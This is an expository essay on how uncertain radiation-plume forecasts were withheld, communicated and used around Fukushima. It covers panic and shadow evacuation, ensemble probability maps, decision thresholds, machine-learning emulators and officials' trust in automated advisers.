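**Using a model outside the conditions it was built for** misled the British government, and the NRC's guess about the Japanese fuel pools was a smaller example. Systems that learn from data are especially prone to this because their answers for unfamiliar cases usually take the same form as those for familiar ones. The formula for the lambs also gave no sign of trouble when scientists applied it to peat. A language model asked about a Japanese reactor might confidently fill the gaps with details of American reactors,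 which its training data probably describe more often.

Anyone using a forecasting system has to ask where its evidence comes from and how the present case differs. If nobody knows whether the difference matters, a small local test is more useful than another calculation. In Cumbria, scientists ran such a test by cutting upland grass twice and measuring the caesium in it, but only after the government had told farmers to expect a three-week ban.

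## Whether publishing uncertain forecasts causes panic

Japanese officials most often defended their silence about the March 2011 forecasts by saying that publishing them could have caused panic. The worry is reasonable. If a government published a map showing a plume heading for a large city, tens of thousands of families might drive away and fill the roads that people close to the plant need. If the wind then turned and the city stayed clean, many of its residents would ignore the next warning, which might be correct.

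The traffic alone could do serious harm. In a hypothetical example, a town near a plant has 2,000 cars to move along a road that carries 1,000 an hour. The town can empty in two hours if nobody else uses the road. If 6,000 cars from places that weren't told to leave join the same queue, the town's last family may wait eight hours, while a plume in a light wind of 1.6 metres per second travels 10 km in less than two hours.

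### What officials said about SPEEDI

Goshi Hosono, the minister for the nuclear crisis, said the government had withheld some information, including SPEEDI data, for fear of "creating a panic", according to *Anger in Japan Over Withheld Radiation Forecasts*, an August 2011 New York Times article. He had also called the early results inaccurate. The two reasons support each other, since an inaccurate map can cause people to flee without making anyone safer.

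The Japan Times' *Ministry hid data on fallout from public* (2012) described an internal science ministry memo of 19 March 2011. According to the memo, the ministry's leaders had decided four days earlier that a forecast "could by no means be released to the public". A ministry official called the memo inaccurate and denied that senior officials had decided anything, which agrees with the government inquiry's later finding.

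Kan Suzuki, the vice-minister at the time, said that nobody had assumed a release of all the radioactive material, and that publishing such an estimate could have panicked the public. The inquiry's final report contradicts his first claim by giving the amounts that the ministry's runs assumed. His claim about panic resembles a remark that the inquiry deleted from its account of the 15 March briefing after other attendees effectively denied it. Suzuki spoke a year after the briefing, so his words do not prove that anyone there was thinking about panic.

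The Japan Meteorological Agency withheld the forecasts it had made for the IAEA because it feared that people would misunderstand them. The chief cabinet secretary, Yukio Edano, said on 4 April that the agency "should have made the data public" with an adequate explanation, according to Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Weather agency ordered to reveal data on projected radiation spread* (2011). The Diet inquiry concluded that the prime minister, Naoto Kan, and key officials also failed to release timely information, because they cared more about averting panic, *Diet panel blasts Kan for poor approach to last year's nuclear disaster* reported in June 2012.

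Fear of panic is a good reason to hesitate over publishing the runs of 15 March, which showed highly radioactive clouds that did not exist. It explains much less about why the hourly forecasts were not published. The agencies did not consider publishing those at first because they thought the calculations did not show anyone's actual dose. They began to discuss publication in late March, and by mid-April they had nearly agreed to release the hourly forecasts on request. The very low values on those maps were also more likely to reassure people falsely than to make them flee.

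Toshiso Kosako, a radiation specialist who resigned as a cabinet adviser in April 2011, said the prime minister's office refused to release the results because officials did not want to answer for costly evacuations if someone later questioned the estimates. Kosako had broken publicly with the government, so he was hardly a neutral witness. Fear of blame and fear of panic would both lead officials to withhold the results, and the surviving record does not clearly distinguish the two motives.

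### The worst-case paper of 25 March

On 25 March 2011 Kan received a 15-page paper he had requested from the Japan Atomic Energy Commission. It described what might happen if the plant went completely out of control. Authorities would then have to order or advise everyone within 250 km to leave, including the 35 million people in greater Tokyo.

The government withheld the paper. A senior official told the Mainichi newspaper that "we decided to treat it as if it never existed" (Quintana, 2012). At an official briefing on 31 March, several companies, including Bosch, asked about the government's worst-case scenario because they had to decide whether to keep staff in Tokyo. A foreign ministry official repeatedly declined to address their concerns.

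Hosono acknowledged the document in January 2012. He said that residents would have had enough time to evacuate and that the government had wanted to avoid "excessive and unnecessary worry". This is a stronger defence than any that officials gave for SPEEDI, because the document described a possible future and required no immediate action from people in Tokyo. A headline about evacuating the capital could also easily have omitted that this was only a possibility.

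His argument about time supports keeping the paper from the newspapers, but not acting as if it didn't exist. Railways, hospitals and neighbouring prefectures would need a great deal of preparation to move 35 million people, and they could not prepare for a scenario they had never seen. The details came out alongside the news that the government's nuclear task force had kept no minutes, which made the secrecy look worse.

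### The Meteorological Society's request

In a message posted on 18 March 2011, Hiroshi Niino, president of the Meteorological Society of Japan, also asked the society's members to hold back uncertain forecasts. Niino (2011) warned that publishing them, or exchanging them in ways that might reach the public, could confuse the government's response. He wrote that disaster response depends on providing a single reliable source of information and acting on it. He told members that the science ministry and other bodies had a reliable prediction system, and that the authorities would issue appropriate information based on it.

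Two days earlier, the Japan Scientists Association had asked for nearly the opposite. It wanted the government to release all the raw data, have experts assess them, and explain both the risks of radiation and the disadvantages of evacuating (Japan Press Weekly, *Scientists association demands raw data on N-crisis*, 2011).

WeatherWatch's *Weather chief draws flak over plea not to release radiation forecasts* reported criticism of Niino's message from within his own society. In April he apologised for explaining himself poorly. Niino (2011) wrote in *3月18日付けの理事長メッセージについて* that he had feared great social disruption if researchers published results from ordinary weather models during an acute emergency. He added that the single-source rule applied only to public safety information in such an emergency, should never restrict research, and no longer fitted an accident that had lasted for weeks.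 He asked the government to release as much as it could so that scientists could check its analysis and citizens could judge for themselves.

By June 2012 Niino's regret was more specific. His rule had depended on the official source publishing something, and he wrote that the society had assumed the government would publish the SPEEDI data. He wrote that he should have called for this in the original message.

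Forecasts were already circulating abroad. On the day of Niino's request, WeatherOnline's English-language bulletin *Accident in the Japanese NPP Fukushima* (2011) showed the plume heading southeast over the ocean and warned that heavy rain on Sunday, followed by northerly winds, would increase the risk around Tokyo. The German and Norwegian weather services also put dispersion maps online.

Koichi Kitazawa, who chaired an independent investigation of the accident, noted in *情報はだれのものか* (2012) that foreign websites had published contamination maps before Japan did. He wrote that people grew alert to data that arrived late and concluded that the government was hiding something. It is uncertain how many people in Japan relied on the foreign maps, and evacuees without power or a computer could not have used them. But the government could no longer keep forecasts from the public by withholding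 its own.

### Panic and leaving without advice

Sociologists who study disasters define panic more narrowly than fear. In *The Nature and Conditions of Panic* (1954), Enrico Quarantelli described it as flight in which people lose self-control and disregard everyone around them. He linked it to people's belief that their way out is closing. Later field research found that such behaviour is rare. People usually check a warning with others, look for their relatives and leave as a family.

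Lee Clarke and Caron Chess argued in *Elites and Panic* (2008) that officials' own fear of public panic can distort what they do. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Communication in the Fukushima Crisis* suggests that this "elite panic" contributed to the silence about SPEEDI.

Radiation might be an exception to the research, since people dread it and cannot see it. During the Three Mile Island accident, Pennsylvania's governor advised only pregnant women and preschool children within 5 miles to leave, about 3,400 people. Cynthia Flynn's 1979 telephone survey for the NRC estimated that about 144,000 people within 15 miles left home, roughly 40 times as many. Families with small children often leave together, which explains some of the difference, but most of the other people who left had not been advised to go.

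These people drove away, generally to stay with relatives or friends, which is not panic in Quarantelli's sense. Planners call it shadow evacuation when people outside the official evacuation area leave on their own initiative. It can still block roads and put frail people at risk on an unnecessary journey. About four in five of the evacuees in Flynn's survey gave confusing information as a reason for leaving. They were responding to contradictory figures and a radio warning about an evacuation that never came, not to a published forecast.

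People also left their homes in Fukushima, even though the forecasts were secret. On 15 March 2011 the government told people 20 to 30 km from the plant to stay indoors, but the city of Minamisoma helped those who wanted to leave. Many drove inland, some of them probably along the plume's path, according to the Government of Japan's final report. The secrecy kept them from learning which way the plume was expected to go.

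The Diet inquiry (NAIIC) surveyed 10,633 evacuees and found that only about a fifth of people in the town hosting the plant knew of the accident when the government first ordered an evacuation. Within 30 km, where orders came late or never, people had to decide for themselves whether to leave. Many complained that television reports reassured them without explaining the accident, according to World Nuclear News' *Fukushima evacuees failed by information flow*. Some later refused to believe that it was safe to lift parts of the evacuation zone.

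The survey took place a year after the accident, and withheld forecasts were only one of many reasons for distrust. Sekiya, in *Risk Communication for Radiation Hazards*, also points to a lecture in Iitate on 25 March 2011, in which a radiation specialist emphasised safety a few weeks before the government told the whole village to evacuate. The survey also cannot show how much trust would have been lost if a published forecast had failed.

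Hosono told Sekiya in 2019 that the government's long, open press conferences had not stopped rumours, and that officials could have rebutted them more firmly early on. But in June 2011, according to a Cabinet Secretariat transcript (2011), he had conceded that the government had not adequately explained how the risk might develop, and that this may itself have made people anxious. This concession weakens his own argument about panic.

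### The American case for restricted release

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) have made a more careful argument for limiting who sees the data. After Fukushima, an NRC task force recommended studying live radiation monitoring around American plants, including whether to put the readings online. It thought public dose data would give people some confidence. In late 2016, the staff's *Evaluation of Real-Time Radiation Monitoring* advised taking no further action.

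They wanted assessment data to go only to the state and local officials responsible for protecting the public, who are trained to interpret it. They argued that wider release could set off shadow evacuations and make the official measures less effective. They also pointed out that live readings would add little to the first decision, which depends on the reactor's condition.

Their technical argument is stronger than their argument about behaviour. Sixteen monitors spaced evenly on a circle one mile from a plant are about 628 metres apart. On a still night, a plume at that distance may be only 236 metres wide, measured between the points where the dose rate falls to a tenth of its peak. In about 62% of possible wind directions, no monitor would be inside the plume. Residents who checked a website would see only low readings, and some might feel safe enough to go outside.

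The NRC staff cite no case in which published readings caused an evacuation. Their account of Fukushima is also unreliable. They write that Japan based protective actions on SPEEDI's maps, but the newspaper report they then cite is correct that officials did not use SPEEDI for evacuation decisions.

According to the staff, none of the operators or local authorities with fixed monitors at ten American sites published live data. The Environmental Protection Agency usually posts readings from its national network online within three hours, after checking abnormal values. That is soon enough to inform the country, but too late for a town an hour or two downwind.

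### Who should see a forecast, and with what advice

Publishing forecasts immediately and without explanation has the weakest support. WHOI quotes a journalist who complained that officials gave reporters "crates and crates of numbers" that few of them could interpret. An unexplained SPEEDI map would have been worse, because its figures did not correspond to anyone's dose.

The evidence for publishing with an explanation is better, though indirect. On 23 March 2011, the Nuclear Safety Commission published a dose reconstruction with warnings about its assumptions. Its map was alarming because it showed high infant thyroid doses outside the evacuation zone. The inquiry's account of the following days describes thyroid surveys and disclosure requests but no mass flight. This is only a partial test, because many people had already left and the map showed past doses, not a forecast.

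The Meteorological Society's position also moved in this direction. In December 2014, a working group that included Niino concluded that forecasts of relative concentration can help people reduce their exposure even when the release is unknown, and that officials should combine these forecasts with measurements. The society's 2014 proposal covers only unit-release forecasts.

The explanation should include advice for people outside the danger area, since they might block the road and authorities can't persuade them to stay at home by saying nothing. In the invented example, persuading 4,000 of the 6,000 extra drivers to stay at home would cut the longest wait from eight hours to four.

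Three Mile Island offers some support for sharing uncertain information only with trained officials, since the NRC's alarming figure did not mislead the state's head of radiation protection. But the warning soon reached the radio, so officials cannot count on keeping such information private.

Restricting forecasts to local officials protects residents only if those officials have time to read them and a duty to act. Fukushima prefecture's emergency office received 86 emails containing forecasts between 12 and 16 March 2011 and threw most of them away, according to *Fukushima governor apologizes for radiation forecast fiasco*. Governor Yuhei Sato said staff had overlooked the data among many other documents. In May 2011 the prefecture had told its assembly about only one fax and one email, according to its own review (2012).

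### When an AI adviser's output leaks

A ministry with an AI adviser will have far more scenarios that could leak. Staff may ask a language model for ten in a morning, and a screenshot of the worst can reach millions of people without the request that produced it. The main assumption should therefore appear in the same sentence or image as the result. "Tokyo evacuates" is dangerous on its own, but "if all cooling fails and crews abandon the plant, Tokyo may have to evacuate" is harder to misquote. The output should also include a timestamp and state whether anyone has observed the event it assumes.

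Withholding forecasts is also less practical than it was in 2011. A frightened resident can now ask a chatbot where the plume is going, and may get a confident answer based on old news and a general weather forecast. If officials have published nothing, the resident has no official forecast to check that answer against.

Kitazawa recommended writing disclosure rules before an emergency, because information during one is never perfect and officials who wait for certainty will publish too late. Niino (2011), in *平成23年東北地方太平洋沖地震（東日本大震災）に際して*, also wanted scientists and officials to decide beforehand how to pass forecasts to the public. When reporters asked the science ministry for SPEEDI results on 15 March, its leaders had no such rule and ended their meeting without a decision.

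A workable rule could be for officials to sort an adviser's outputs by what people can do with them. If a forecast could change what residents do that day, officials would publish it with advice within a fixed time, perhaps 30 minutes. They would immediately send a worst-case scenario to the people who must plan for it and release it to the public, with a plain statement of what would have to happen for it to occur. Staff could withhold drafts and faulty runs during the emergency, but would log them and publish them by a set date. If one leaked earlier, a spokesperson could explain within minutes what assumptions were behind it and why nobody had acted on it.

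## Whether uncertainty can be stated so that officials act on it well

SPEEDI's defenders and critics agree that its maps of March 2011 were hard to read because the contours showed real dose units for a hypothetical release. This problem was easy to fix. Foster and colleagues' guide shows that NARAC leaves dose units off its grey maps for unknown releases and labels each contour "No guidelines specified. Possibly contaminated area".

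Nobody could have mistaken a SPEEDI map with a label like NARAC's for proof that doses were tiny. But the label probably would not have changed an evacuation order, because the ministers who drew the evacuation zones never saw the hourly maps. NARAC's label also recommends checking the area with monitoring surveys, but Fukushima's monitoring centre was already using SPEEDI to plan measurements.

Officials need more than a warning that a forecast is uncertain. NISA attached such a warning to its venting forecast, but officials also needed to know what the uncertainty meant for a particular decision, such as whether to keep a town indoors.

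### How an ensemble becomes a map of chances

Forecasters can estimate the uncertainty by running an ensemble. They collect several versions of the weather forecast and choose several plausible releases that differ in start time, amount and height. They run the dispersion model once for every combination, so ten forecasts and five releases give 50 runs. For each place on the map, a program counts the runs in which the dose exceeds a limit, such as the dose at which officials would order an evacuation. If the dose in a town exceeds the limit in 15 of the 50 runs, the map shows 30% there.

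That percentage measures how far the runs agree. It equals the town's real chance only if the runs represent the real possibilities in the right proportions. It also assumes that a release happens. If engineers put the chance of a release today at 50%, the town's chance falls from 30% to 15%.

The map also doesn't show how high the dose would be, since a run that barely exceeds the limit counts the same as one that exceeds it tenfold. NKS (2022), a Nordic nuclear safety research programme, makes this point in its slides. A percentile map does show doses, such as the one that 90% of runs stay below, but users find it harder to judge uncertainty from it. NKS suggests looking at particular places of interest, which is easier.

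### The European case studies

The European research project CONFIDENCE tested ensembles on two hypothetical accidents and on Fukushima. *Uncertainty propagation in atmospheric dispersion models for radiological emergencies* (Korsakissok, Périllat and colleagues, 2020) summarises the results.

One hypothetical accident was a four-hour release from the Borssele nuclear plant in the Netherlands. The start time was uncertain by six hours either way, the release height could be from 0 to 100 metres, and the amount released could be three times the central estimate or a third of it. Teams from several countries ran their own models, with between 10 and 650 runs each.

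On a day with steady wind and a fixed release, the runs agreed closely, and the map showed high percentages inside one area and zero outside it. When the teams also varied the release, the area with some chance of contamination grew and the percentages inside it fell. In some runs the plume now went northeast, where none had gone before, because the wind differed at other possible start times.

This is a problem for an official who acts only above a fixed percentage. Suppose a town lies under the plume in every run if the release starts at noon. If the release could start at any time in 12 hours, and the wind blows towards the town for four of them, the map shows about 33%. An official who requires 50% would protect the town in the first case but not in the second, only because less is known about the reactor.

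The worst runs are also hard to use. On a day when a warm front brought rain and turning winds, the teams' median estimates of the distance at which a person could inhale a thyroid dose of 50 millisieverts ranged from 15 to 40 km. A few runs put that distance beyond 100 km. Korsakissok and colleagues ask what an emergency centre should do with such outliers but do not settle the question.

The second hypothetical accident was a fire on a floating nuclear plant off the coast of Norway. Two teams used the same 10 weather scenarios and 5 release scenarios, but their median estimates of deposition near the source differed by a factor of more than five. An ensemble built on a single model would not have shown this difference.

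For Fukushima, the teams simulated 14 to 16 March 2011 with a weather ensemble and nine published estimates of the release. At a station in Fukushima city, 58 km northwest of the plant, all the ensembles shown included the measured values in their range. They also captured when the rain began, which a single forecast usually gets wrong. But the range was very wide. The highest measured caesium concentration was about 30 Bq per cubic metre, while some runs reached several hundred or a thousand. The middle half of the runs, which an official might take as the sensible estimate, underestimated the dose rates.

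The Fukushima test was also easier than a real emergency. Researchers had worked out the nine releases afterwards using measurements, and officials in March 2011 had nothing comparable.

### What officials made of the uncertainty

The most detailed tests took place in Britain, where a group of scientists called SAGE advises COBR, the government's crisis committee. *Presenting Uncertain Information in Radiological Emergencies* (French, Argyris and colleagues, 2016) describes two exercises with people who might serve on SAGE after a nuclear accident.

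In September 2014, the participants followed an invented accident at a plant on the south coast of England. They wanted a "reasonable worst case", meaning a severe outcome that leaves out the least likely possibilities. They disagreed about what the term meant in practice. Some wanted an upper limit that new information would never exceed, but others replied that no such limit existed while the release continued. The organisers suggested that extra contours might make the accident look larger than it was, but the participants strongly agreed that experts would not be misled.

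The second exercise, in November 2015, tested that confidence. Thirteen people, chaired by a government chief scientist, played SAGE and had an hour to prepare advice for COBR. In the exercise, a moderate release had already happened and a much larger one might follow. The group received four scenarios that combined different releases and weather, instead of one worst case.

The four scenarios led to a broader discussion than the single worst case had. But the group soon dropped two of them and treated the most severe as its worst case, even though the organisers had explained that it was not an upper limit. Someone estimated a 10% chance of a second release and a 50% chance that such a release would be very large, so the chance of a very large second release was 5%. For much of the meeting, the participants talked as if it were much higher. When one of them noticed, the group decided that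 its advice would have been the same because it was planning for the worst case.

These were small exercises without a control group, and the accident and some participants changed between them. They still suggest that a correct number can have little effect on a group used to planning for one bad outcome. French and colleagues recommend three to five scenarios, with a short list of consequences for each. They advise against defining words such as "likely" as percentages unless the whole government adopts the same definitions, because nobody has time to learn a new vocabulary during an emergency.

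A map of probabilities is especially easy to misread because it looks like a map of the plume. Its contours spread from the plant, so a reader may take the 10% line for the edge of the contamination. Even a short sentence can be ambiguous. "A 30% chance that the plume will reach Warwick this afternoon" might refer to any detectable radiation or only to a harmful amount, and some readers may think the plume will cover 30% of the town.

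In *Uncertainty visualization using maps for nuclear and radiological emergencies*, Nagy, Perko and colleagues (2020) presented five designs of a probability map for deciding where people should shelter. The audiences included 21 decision-makers in Slovakia, 19 experts and decision-makers at an international workshop, three officials in Spain, 53 experts at a conference, and students in Greece and Scandinavia. The researchers collected comments but did not measure decisions. Even the experts could not name a preferred design, because they thought the best choice depended on the task.

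Observers also attended 11 national exercises in six countries and one international exercise. Officials had trouble even with plume maps that showed no probabilities. Some maps had no legend or did not make clear whether the release was happening or only predicted. Some used millisieverts per hour and others milliroentgens per hour, units that differ by a factor of about 100. In one exercise, experts emailed maps and doses to decision-makers, who replied with many questions that would have used up warning time in a real accident.

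Some evidence suggests that showing uncertainty can help. Nagy and colleagues cite a study from 2000 in which showing uncertainty led to more correct decisions and did not slow people down on difficult tasks. Time pressure may change which design works best. *Evaluating the impact of visualization of wildfire hazard upon decision-making under uncertainty* found that the type of map made little difference when people had time to think. When they had to hurry, they did best with a map in rainbow-like colours and worse with more carefully designed ones. Text and simplified boundaries were among the worst.

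Nagy and colleagues recommend two to five levels of uncertainty, a full legend and training before an emergency. They also propose giving each forecast a single grade for overall reliability, on a scale of five lettered colours modelled on the French food label Nutri-Score. A single grade would work badly for a unit-release forecast, because the predicted direction might rate a B and the predicted doses only an E.

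### American maps for experts and for officials

The United States makes separate versions of a forecast for specialists and for the officials they advise. The technical version describes the release, weather and measurements behind the forecast. The briefing version uses plain language and includes only what an official needs to choose an action. A specialist presents the briefing version in person, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2014). Neither version is meant for the public.

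Each briefing product has three pages. The first is a map whose legend, if possible, describes what officials should consider doing in each coloured area. The second lists the key points about evacuation, sheltering or protecting workers. The third contains background notes for the presenter, which the official does not see. Every page has the production time, a reminder to check for updates, and telephone numbers for technical questions and for advice.

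The first page must also state whether forecasters only estimated the release behind the map or adjusted it to fit measurements, and whether they still expect a plume in the area or think it has passed. This information would have answered some of the questions that confused officials in the European exercises, and made it harder for readers to take the American worst-case runs for Fukushima as predictions.

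The format still has a serious gap because it shows officials one boundary around each area, without indicating how far that boundary might move if the wind or the release turned out differently. The laboratory developed the products with feedback from several agencies, but agency approval is weaker evidence than a test of whether the products help officials make better decisions.

### When a chance is high enough to act

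Officials who fully understand a forecast probability of 30% must still decide whether people should leave. *Accurate and fast prediction of radioactive pollution by kriging* (Périllat, Girard and Korsakissok, 2025) describes the two possible mistakes. Officials may fail to protect an area that the plume reaches, or impose harmful measures on an area that it misses. Decision theory has a simple rule for weighing these mistakes.

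Let C be the harm done by acting, L the harm that acting would prevent if the plume came, and p the chance that it comes. Acting costs C whatever happens. Waiting costs L with probability p, or pL on average. Acting is therefore better when pL is greater than C, which means:

p > C / L

Suppose a plume would give people outdoors an inhaled dose of 400 millisieverts. By the Japanese regulator's figures for sheltering, the dose would be 100 millisieverts in a wooden house and 20 in an airtight concrete hospital. If each sievert adds five percentage points to the risk of fatal cancer, leaving before the plume arrives would prevent 50 deaths per 10,000 people in the houses and 10 per 10,000 in the hospital. The table compares these numbers with invented figures for deaths caused by the journey.

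| Who would move, and how | Deaths caused per 10,000 | Deaths prevented per 10,000 if the plume comes | Move if the chance is above | Order at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy families, by car | 1 | 50 | 2% | Leave |
| Hospital patients, hurried onto buses | 200 | 10 | No chance is high enough | Stay |
| Hospital patients, with ambulances and beds ready | 5 | 10 | 50% | Stay for now |

The same forecast therefore justifies ordering the families to leave and the hospital patients to stay. If all the families stayed, the average result would be 15 deaths per 10,000, against 1 if they left. For the patients, staying would cause an average of 3 deaths per 10,000, against 200 if they were evacuated by bus. Moving the patients by bus would not be justified even if the plume were certain to arrive, but preparation would lower the threshold for evacuating the hospital to a probability that a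 forecast might reach.

A 30% chance of exceeding the limit in the town has to include the chance of a release. Officials could get that figure by multiplying a 60% chance that the containment fails today by one half, if half the ensemble runs that assume a release exceed the limit in the town.

### Where the rule fails

Often nobody can supply p. French and colleagues doubt that experts could agree on the chance of a large release in the first hours, when the people who know the reactor best are busy trying to control it. Officials can still use the rule by asking how low the chance would have to be for the order to change. If estimates range from 5% to 60%, the families should leave whichever estimate is right, so the experts don't need to agree on one. For the prepared hospital, the threshold falls within that range, so a better estimate would be useful.

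The rule also compares acting now with never acting, and ignores the option of waiting. This matters most for irreversible steps, such as moving patients on ventilators. Suppose a new weather forecast is due in two hours, and there will still be time to move the patients afterwards. The forecast has a one-in-three chance of raising the 30% to 80%, and a two-in-three chance of lowering it to 5%.

Moving the prepared patients now leads to 5 deaths per 10,000, and never moving them leads to 3 on average. Waiting for the new forecast, and moving them only if the chance rises, leads to about 2. The families gain nothing by waiting, since both 80% and 5% are above their threshold of 2%, and a delay might put them on the road under the plume. Participants in the British exercise asked for a timeline showing when each uncertainty was likely to be resolved, which this calculation requires.

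A low threshold produces many false alarms. If officials evacuated families every time the chance was 2%, the plume would miss them 49 times out of 50, and each false alarm might make people less willing to leave the next time. C would have to include that future harm, which is very hard to estimate. The rule also treats a death on a bus this week as equal to a cancer death in 30 years. Officials may reasonably weigh those deaths differently, and forecasters can't make that choice for them.

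### Faster weather and dispersion models

Machine learning has removed one obstacle to using ensembles, the time they take to run. AI weather models now rival conventional ones while using a small fraction of the computing power, so a nuclear agency could produce many versions of the weather itself instead of waiting for a forecast centre. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run an AI ensemble operationally since July 2025. But its grid cells are about 30 km wide, too coarse to capture the sea breezes and valley winds around a coastal plant.

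Emulators speed up the next step. They are programs that learn from many completed runs of a dispersion model to reproduce its results without repeating the calculation. Murat, Gabrielli and Sanchez Espinoza (2026), in *A Deep Learning Surrogate Model for Rapid Prediction of Atmospheric Radioisotope Dispersion*, trained a neural network on runs of JRODOS, a system that many European regulators use. One prediction took about 0.08 seconds instead of about 135. Fifty runs one after another would take the network about four seconds and JRODOS nearly two hours, in which time a plume in a light wind could travel more than 10 km.

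The network located the plume correctly in most test cases. It tended to overestimate the highest doses because the developers had penalised it for underestimating them. It failed when the plume stayed close to the plant and caused very high doses there. This is worrying because people near a plant in still air may be in the most danger, and because SPEEDI also failed in such conditions.

The French nuclear regulator has been developing a different emulator, for maps of thyroid dose. Its conventional model takes a few minutes per run, and its emergency centre usually has to deliver a first assessment within an hour, so hundreds of runs would take too long. Périllat and colleagues compressed each map of 2,196 values into nine numbers and used a statistical method called kriging to predict those nine from wind speed, rain and details of the release.

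They checked the compression by comparing the area above 50 millisieverts on the original and reconstructed maps. The area shared by the two zones, divided by the total area that either covered, was above 0.8 in 75.5% of the tests. This score does not include errors from predicting the nine numbers. The emulator also assumes that the weather stays the same throughout the release, but the weather changed during the Fukushima release.

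Developers are also speeding up forecasts of toxic gas. A deep learning model called ST-GasNet takes a few minutes where existing models can take hours, according to insideHPC's *LLNL Deep Learning Model Predicts Toxic Plume Movement* (2025). One weakness of programs that learn only from past readings is that they do not contain the physical laws that govern how air carries material. *Atmospheric Diffusion-Guided Spatio-Temporal Transformer for Nuclear Radiation Forecasting* (2026) presents a model that adds those laws to the network.

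These faster models don't predict what the reactor will release. Murat and colleagues trained their network on a single release, in which material escaped from a height of 150 metres within half an hour. The French emulator accepts different release amounts, but a person has to enter them. Even after years of study and thousands of measurements, the nine estimates of the Fukushima release that CONFIDENCE used differ by a factor of seven for caesium-137 and nine for iodine-131.

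More runs can even create false confidence by making a wrong answer more precise. With 50 random runs, a result of 30% has a statistical error of about 6.5 percentage points. With 50,000 runs, the error shrinks to 0.2 points, and the forecaster could print 30.0%. But if the forecaster assumed that the release was equally likely at any hour, and the containment will in fact fail in the evening, when the wind blows towards the town, the true chance might be 90%.

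In his lecture to the Science Council of Japan, Yamazawa similarly argues that detailed plume maps look precise but don't show how large their unavoidable error is. He proposes coarser forecasts that give a range for each area and block of hours, based on the spread of the computed values within it.

Faster computing helps most once measurements arrive and forecasters can use them to narrow the range of possible releases. Berkeley Lab's *Fast Machine Learning Enabled Uncertainty Quantification for Radiological Mapping* (2026) reports a method that calculates the uncertainty of a measured radiation map. It took 13 seconds on test data, compared with 474 seconds for an older method. A survey team could use it to find within seconds where another measurement would help most, but only after radioactive material has escaped.

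### What an adviser's message should contain

An official needs to know what is established, what the forecaster has assumed, what would change the advice, and what the deadline for deciding is. The table sets these out for the 24-hour forecast that the local headquarters near the Fukushima plant received at 02:32 on 15 March 2011. The table covers only people west and northwest of the plant, outside the evacuated zone.

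| Part of the message | What staff could have written at 03:00 |
|---|---|
| Known | Units 1 and 3 have exploded. The forecast wind will carry air from the plant south in the morning, west in the afternoon and northwest from the evening. |
| Assumed | The plant leaks steadily all day. Nobody knows how much, so the map shows no doses. The plume may arrive three hours earlier than forecast. |
| Advice | Be indoors by 10:00. Do not start a journey northwest in the afternoon. |
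| What would change it | A new wind forecast, or rain in the plume's path. If dose rates at the plant gate jump, act at once. |
| Decide by | 08:00 |

If the plume is due over the land to the west at 13:00 but may be three hours early, people must be indoors by 10:00. Officials need perhaps two hours to reach them, so the deadline for a decision is about 08:00. The three-hour margin comes from Chino's later comparison, so a forecaster that night would have had to guess it and should have said so.

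The message contains no probability because nobody could have calculated one at 03:00. It does not need one, because staying indoors for a day does little harm if the plant leaks less than feared. A proposal to evacuate a hospital would need to include the estimated probability of a release, the name of the person who estimated it, and the probability at which the advice would change.

A language model could draft such a message quickly, but it might invent a plausible figure where one is missing. Staff can guard against this by requiring it to copy all times and assumptions from the record of the forecast run, and to write "unknown" where the record has no entry. They should calculate the deadline separately, because officials cannot use good advice that arrives too late.

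## How trust in an automated adviser is calibrated under time pressure

An official who receives a clear forecast in time still has to decide how much to trust it. Trust is calibrated when the official relies on the adviser as much as its reliability in that case warrants. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) similarly defines appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly.

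An official needs to know how accurate an automated adviser is in the current conditions, not only on average. Suppose that forecasts of a plume's direction are right 95% of the time in a steady wind, which blows on 80% of days, and 50% of the time in the nearly still air of the other 20%. Overall, they are right 86% of the time. An official who assumes that every forecast has an 86% chance of being right will trust the forecasts slightly too little on windy days and far too much on still ones.

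### Use, misuse and disuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished four ways people deal with automation. Use means that operators choose when to switch it on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. In abuse, designers and managers automate a task without enough thought for the people who have to work with the result.

SPEEDI was a case of disuse in March 2011, at least during the hours when its directions were right. The false match at Three Mile Island resembles misuse, although a person made the calculation. Japan's emergency manual of 2000 comes close to abuse, because its procedure depended on a computed dose and included no steps for officials to follow if none arrived.

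Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse of automation. These often arise because designers overlook how rare the danger is. Suppose a warning system detects 95% of dangerous hours and gives a false alarm in 5% of safe ones. If one hour in 1,000 is dangerous, about 98% of its alarms are false, and operators will soon ignore it. At Fukushima, however, officials rejected the forecasts because an input was missing, not because of repeated false alarms.

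### Why people abandon some algorithms and prefer others

People can also abandon a good adviser after seeing it make ordinary mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies in which participants could earn money by relying on accurate forecasts. In the first, 361 people predicted how well business students had done on their course. Some first saw 15 predictions from a statistical model and how each turned out. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay.

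The model beat the participants in all five studies. In a second task, ranking American states by number of airline passengers, people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the studies, 741 participants saw both the model and a human forecaster perform, and 83% of them saw the model do better, but as a group they were less willing to bet on it than people who had never seen it perform.

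Some loss of trust after an error is rational. Suppose an official thinks an adviser is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or poor (right 60% of the time). Three correct forecasts in a row raise the probability that it is good to 77%, and one wrong forecast then lowers it to 46%. But most of the people who had seen both forecasters could not justify their choice this way, because they had watched the alternative do worse.

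Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice (163 pounds) and let them revise their guess. Some participants were told that the advice came from other people, others that it came from an algorithm. The researchers measured how far each person moved:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

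Someone who first estimated 143 pounds, was advised 163 and settled on 152 would score 9/20, or 0.45. The average score was 0.45 when the advice was labelled as an algorithm's and 0.30 when the same advice was labelled as coming from people. The difference was 0.42 standard deviations, a small to medium effect.

The two results are compatible. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, and people in the 2015 studies who had not seen the model make one also preferred it or were indifferent. People also favour their own judgement over anyone else's. In another of Logg's experiments, 88% chose an algorithm over a fellow participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves.

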